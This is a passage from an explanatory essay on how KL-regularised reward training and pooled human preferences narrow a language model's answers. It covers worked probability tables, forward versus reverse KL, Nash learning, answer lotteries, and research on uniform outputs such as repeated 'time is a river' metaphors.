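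The way developers sample from the model can change these proportions. If they always take the most probable token, every answer will be in favor of the reserve. Many systems also have a "temperature" setting, which shifts probability toward the more likely tokens when it is below 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between tokens, so if a single token determines which kind of answer the model gives, 60:40 becomes about 69:31.

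### From a slight preference to near certainty

Training on a reward changes the proportions much more. Developers usually start from a base model, often one already fine-tuned on demonstrations, and penalise the new policy for moving too far away from it. They maximise

E[r(y)] − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base),

where π is the new policy, π_base is the base model, and r(y) is the reward for response y. The strength β sets how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. The penalty averages over the new policy's own responses, which makes it a reverse KL, although Zeng and colleagues call it forward.

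The best policy multiplies each base probability by the exponential of strength times reward:

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π ‖ π*)].

Z does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

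If the base model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.5, the new policy favors the higher-reward response by odds of e^(0.5β) to 1. These odds are about 1.6 to 1 at a strength of 1 and 148 to 1 at a strength of 10. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer the higher-reward response, but at a strength of 10 the policy produces it more than 99% of the time.

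The four answers about the valley show what this does to a pooled reward. Their fitted rewards were 0.54 for M, 0.32 for A, −0.32 for B and −0.54 for C. Suppose the base model gives each answer a probability of 25%.

| Strength | M (both cases) | A (reserve) | B (farm) | C (declines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 39% | 31% | 17% | 13% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.02% | 0.002% |
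| 30 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

Most people prefer A to M, yet at a strength of 10 the policy gives M nine times in ten. A pooled reward can thus lead a policy to give, with near certainty, a bland answer that nobody ranks first. Halpern and colleagues warn that a seemingly minor error in the reward model can become a large one in the policy.

The base model still has some influence. If it had learned from people who mostly took sides, it might answer A 57% of the time, B 38%, M 4% and C 1%. At a strength of 10, A would remain the most common answer, with about 61%, and M would have most of the rest. At a strength of 20, M would have about 85%. Developers can therefore change the usual answer from the majority's favourite to the compromise by increasing the strength, without changing the reward.

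*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every response the base model can produce keeps some probability under this objective, and describes this as preventing mode collapse. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is weak because that probability can be tiny. With equal base probabilities and a strength of 10, B appears about once in 6,000 answers.

### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

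The rewritten objective contains the reverse KL divergence from the new policy to π*. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that the KL penalty determines the target distribution as well as the divergence that training minimises. In common settings, the target itself has most of its probability in one place. They argue that blaming the loss of variety on reverse KL because it is mode-seeking, and recommending forward KL instead, overlooks the penalty's effect on the target.

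The four answers illustrate the point. If developers use the forward penalty, (1/β) × KL(π_base ‖ π), the best policy is

π_base(y) / [β × (λ − r(y))],

where the constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With equal base probabilities and a strength of 10, this gives M 85%, A 10%, B 3% and C 2%. The less popular answers do better than under the reverse penalty, but M still dominates.

A second problem arises when several answers have equal rewards, as when a program marks each answer right or wrong. Under both formulas, two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model. If the base model writes one correct proof 99 times as often as another, perfect training at any strength leaves that ratio unchanged.

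GX-Chen and colleagues therefore rescale the rewards so that the target gives substantial probability to every high-reward region. For the two proofs, the reverse-penalty formula implies that the rarer one needs an extra reward of ln(99)/10 = 0.46 to become as common as the other at a strength of 10. The team reports greater variety and better performance for language models and for models that generate chemical structures. The rescaling works with a penalty in either direction, and both directions fail without it.

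Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, do blame reverse KL. They work on mathematical proofs that a program can check, and they choose their target explicitly: the base model's distribution with all incorrect proofs removed. They then train a policy towards this target using an alpha-divergence, with a setting that moves between forward KL at 0 and reverse KL at 1. (Minka's scale, described earlier, runs the other way.)

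Settings near reverse KL gave the best results with one attempt at each theorem, while settings near forward KL solved the most theorems with 256 attempts at each, more than any other method tested. Extra attempts help only if the model writes different proofs. Developers can therefore use the setting to choose how much reliability to give up for variety.

The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because the choice of divergence matters only because real training falls short of the target. They do differ on the target itself. Kruszewski and colleagues accept the base model's proportions among correct proofs, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues want to make rare correct proofs more likely. When a policy is trained on input from people who disagree, the shape of the target matters more than the choice of divergence, since a policy that matched the target in the table perfectly would still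 answer M 90% of the time.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to maximising average reward itself, and argues that a KL penalty only resists the resulting pressure to collapse. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. For the same reason, a hedging agent gains nothing by drawing lots. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the answer, which strengthens the push towards good answers that the policy rarely gives. The policy then gives answers in proportion to their rewards.

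Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, make a similar change for image generators. They generate several images per prompt and train the model until the images' relative probabilities match the exponentials of their rewards. In a small test with several rewarded clusters, ordinary reward training ended up in one cluster even with a KL penalty, while TMPO covered them all. On a large image model, they report 9.1% more diversity on average than the best earlier methods.

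*Beyond RLHF* (2025) points out a dilemma in the usual objective. As developers collect more data, they should rely less on the penalty, but with no penalty the best policy gives the same answer every time. The paper instead assumes that preferences reveal the probabilities of an ideal language model. In the simplest version, if 60% of people prefer one response to another, the ideal model produces them at odds of 60 to 40.

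All of these methods can preserve variety that the rewards capture, but they cannot restore distinctions lost when the comparisons were pooled. For the valley's pooled scores, the simplest version of the ideal model in *Beyond RLHF* corresponds to the row with a strength of 1, where M is still the most common answer.

### Nash learning and lotteries over answers

Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies and never computes a single score. Each policy produces a response, and a model of human preferences estimates the chance that a randomly drawn person prefers one to the other. The solution is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In practice, developers approach it by training a policy against its own earlier versions.

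In the valley example, this policy always answers A, because 60% of people prefer A to each of the other answers. Everyone prefers M to C, but this no longer helps M. Adding exact copies of an answer also no longer changes the result, although adding near-copies still can.

Nash learning mixes answers only when no answer beats all the others. If one does, the policy gives that answer every time, even if the majority preferring it is only 51%. No answer beats all the others when majority preferences form a cycle, as they did for the three theories under My Favorite Option. If three equal groups of people held those rankings, the policy would give each answer a third of the time.

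Halpern and colleagues report that the method's worst-case loss of average value is as small as any rule can achieve from one anonymous comparison per person, assuming each person follows a Bradley-Terry model. But like any rule limited to such comparisons, it lacks information about how strongly people feel. It chooses A whether the groups value M at 1 or at 9, even though M has the higher average value at 9.

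A developer who wants both groups to get something can use a lottery between A and B. The table assumes that both groups value M at only 1.

| Policy | Expected value for group 1 (60%) | Expected value for group 2 (40%) | Average over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| A 60% of the time, B 40% | 6 | 4 | 5.2 |
| A or B with equal chances | 5 | 5 | 5 |

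The even lottery is better than M for both groups if both value M below 5, so we can rank it above M without comparing one group's values with the other's. Choosing between the lottery and always answering A requires that comparison, because one group gains and the other loses.

Halpern and colleagues describe a way to learn such a mixture without first sorting people into groups. Their method trains a small set of reward models so that the share of models scoring one response above another matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer A to B, for example, three of five models would score A higher. A system that picks one of the corresponding policies at random for each request preserves the variety of views over many requests. Halpern and colleagues think this could be especially useful in creative work.

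Lotteries make a system inconsistent. Under an even lottery, two residents who ask the same question have a 50% chance of getting opposite advice. A resident who dislikes the first answer can also ask again, which raises the overall chance of seeing the preferred answer from 50% to 75%. A developer could stop repeat requests from changing the answer by drawing once for each person and keeping the result, but then about half the residents would never receive the answer they value.

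Inconsistency is worse in a task with many steps. An agent that drew a new plan at random each day might plant trees in the valley on Monday and clear them for crops on Tuesday, like Armstrong's robot wasting its turns walking back and forth. In such a task, the agent should draw once and keep to the plan.

The expected values in the table are also of little help with a single, irreversible decision. If the government divides the valley only once, a lottery leaves one group with 10 and the other with 0. Over a hundred similar valleys, separate draws would give both groups a substantial share, but a patient who receives the wrong drug does not benefit when other patients receive the right one. For such decisions, a compromise that both groups find tolerable may be better even if its average value is slightly lower. A lottery is also a poor response to disagreement about facts. If 40% of raters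 are wrong about a safe dose, giving the wrong dose in 40% of answers harms patients without respecting anyone's values.

### Do tuned language models give uniform answers?

If reward training concentrates probability as the formula predicts, chatbots should repeat themselves on questions with many good answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked language models 100 open-ended questions drawn from real conversations and collected 50 responses per question from each model. They measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, where 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity between responses was above 0.8. Between responses from different models, average similarities were 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, models from many developers compared time to a river.

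Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, accept that the responses are concentrated but question how much the similarity scores show. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for pairs of responses to unrelated questions, which typically have a similarity of only about 0.11. But two answers to the same question share a topic and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of pairs expressing different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains after a fairer comparison.

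They also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects they tried. Neither group measured how similar people's answers to the same questions are, which would be the most helpful comparison. If most people would also compare time to a river, a model that copied them perfectly would do the same.

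Even if models were clearly more uniform than people, that wouldn't establish the cause. Suppose a base model writes river metaphors 40% of the time, and the reward model scores them 0.2 above the alternatives. Reward training at a strength of 10 raises their share to 83%. But a base model that already wrote them 80% of the time would give nearly the same result without reward training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models may resemble each other because their developers use similar data or train on text from other models, but they regard the cause as unresolved.

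Evidence of a loss of variety is more direct for problems with checkable answers. Kruszewski and colleagues cite studies in which base models could already find the solutions given enough attempts, while models trained with reinforcement learning gained less from extra attempts. This supports the idea that reward training narrows a model's answers, but mathematical problems do not involve conflicting values. The evidence about values is more limited. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 judgements on each example and found that reward models matched human ratings less well where people's preferences differed between responses of similar quality. This is consistent with a pooled reward losing information about disagreement, but it does not show that the loss caused the repeated metaphors.

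The two groups also disagree about remedies. Jiang and colleagues found that a sampling method meant to increase variety left most responses similar, and argued that changes to training are also needed. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that this method may not increase variety at all, and show that changing the prompt does. Alternatives to the river also appeared under the default prompt, which suggests that the models had not lost them entirely. A better prompt can help a user who knows to ask for something unusual, but most users will see the default output.

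### Blending views and setting them out

A single answer can represent disagreement, just as a variety of answers can. M does this by setting out both the case for the reserve and the case for the farm. It keeps both positions intact, like an ensemble of weather forecasts that shows a storm over each town. Recommending that 60% of the valley become a reserve would blend them into a third position, and saying that the valley should "serve both people and nature" would leave out what the two positions disagree about.

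M can therefore be much more useful than a blend, but its value depends on why someone asks. A resident deciding how to vote might value it at 9, while one who wants help writing a speech for the reserve might value it at 1, because half of it argues for the other side. A pooled reward model may also fail to distinguish M from a vague answer, since both score well if most raters place them below their own side's case and above the opposing one.

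A model can offer a range of ideas within one answer and still give nearly the same answer every time, as Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors show. Of the 750 responses, 132 offered several metaphors to choose from, and most of these responses came from five models. The variety across all the responses was equivalent to about six equally common metaphors, but among the responses that committed to one metaphor, it was equivalent to fewer than two.

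Halpern and colleagues list several ways to serve people with different views, including showing a set of answers, writing a consensus statement, and choosing the answer that matches a user's stated preference. A set of answers can mislead if it gives equal space to a view that 95% of people hold and one that 5% hold, so the answers may need to be labeled with how common each view is.
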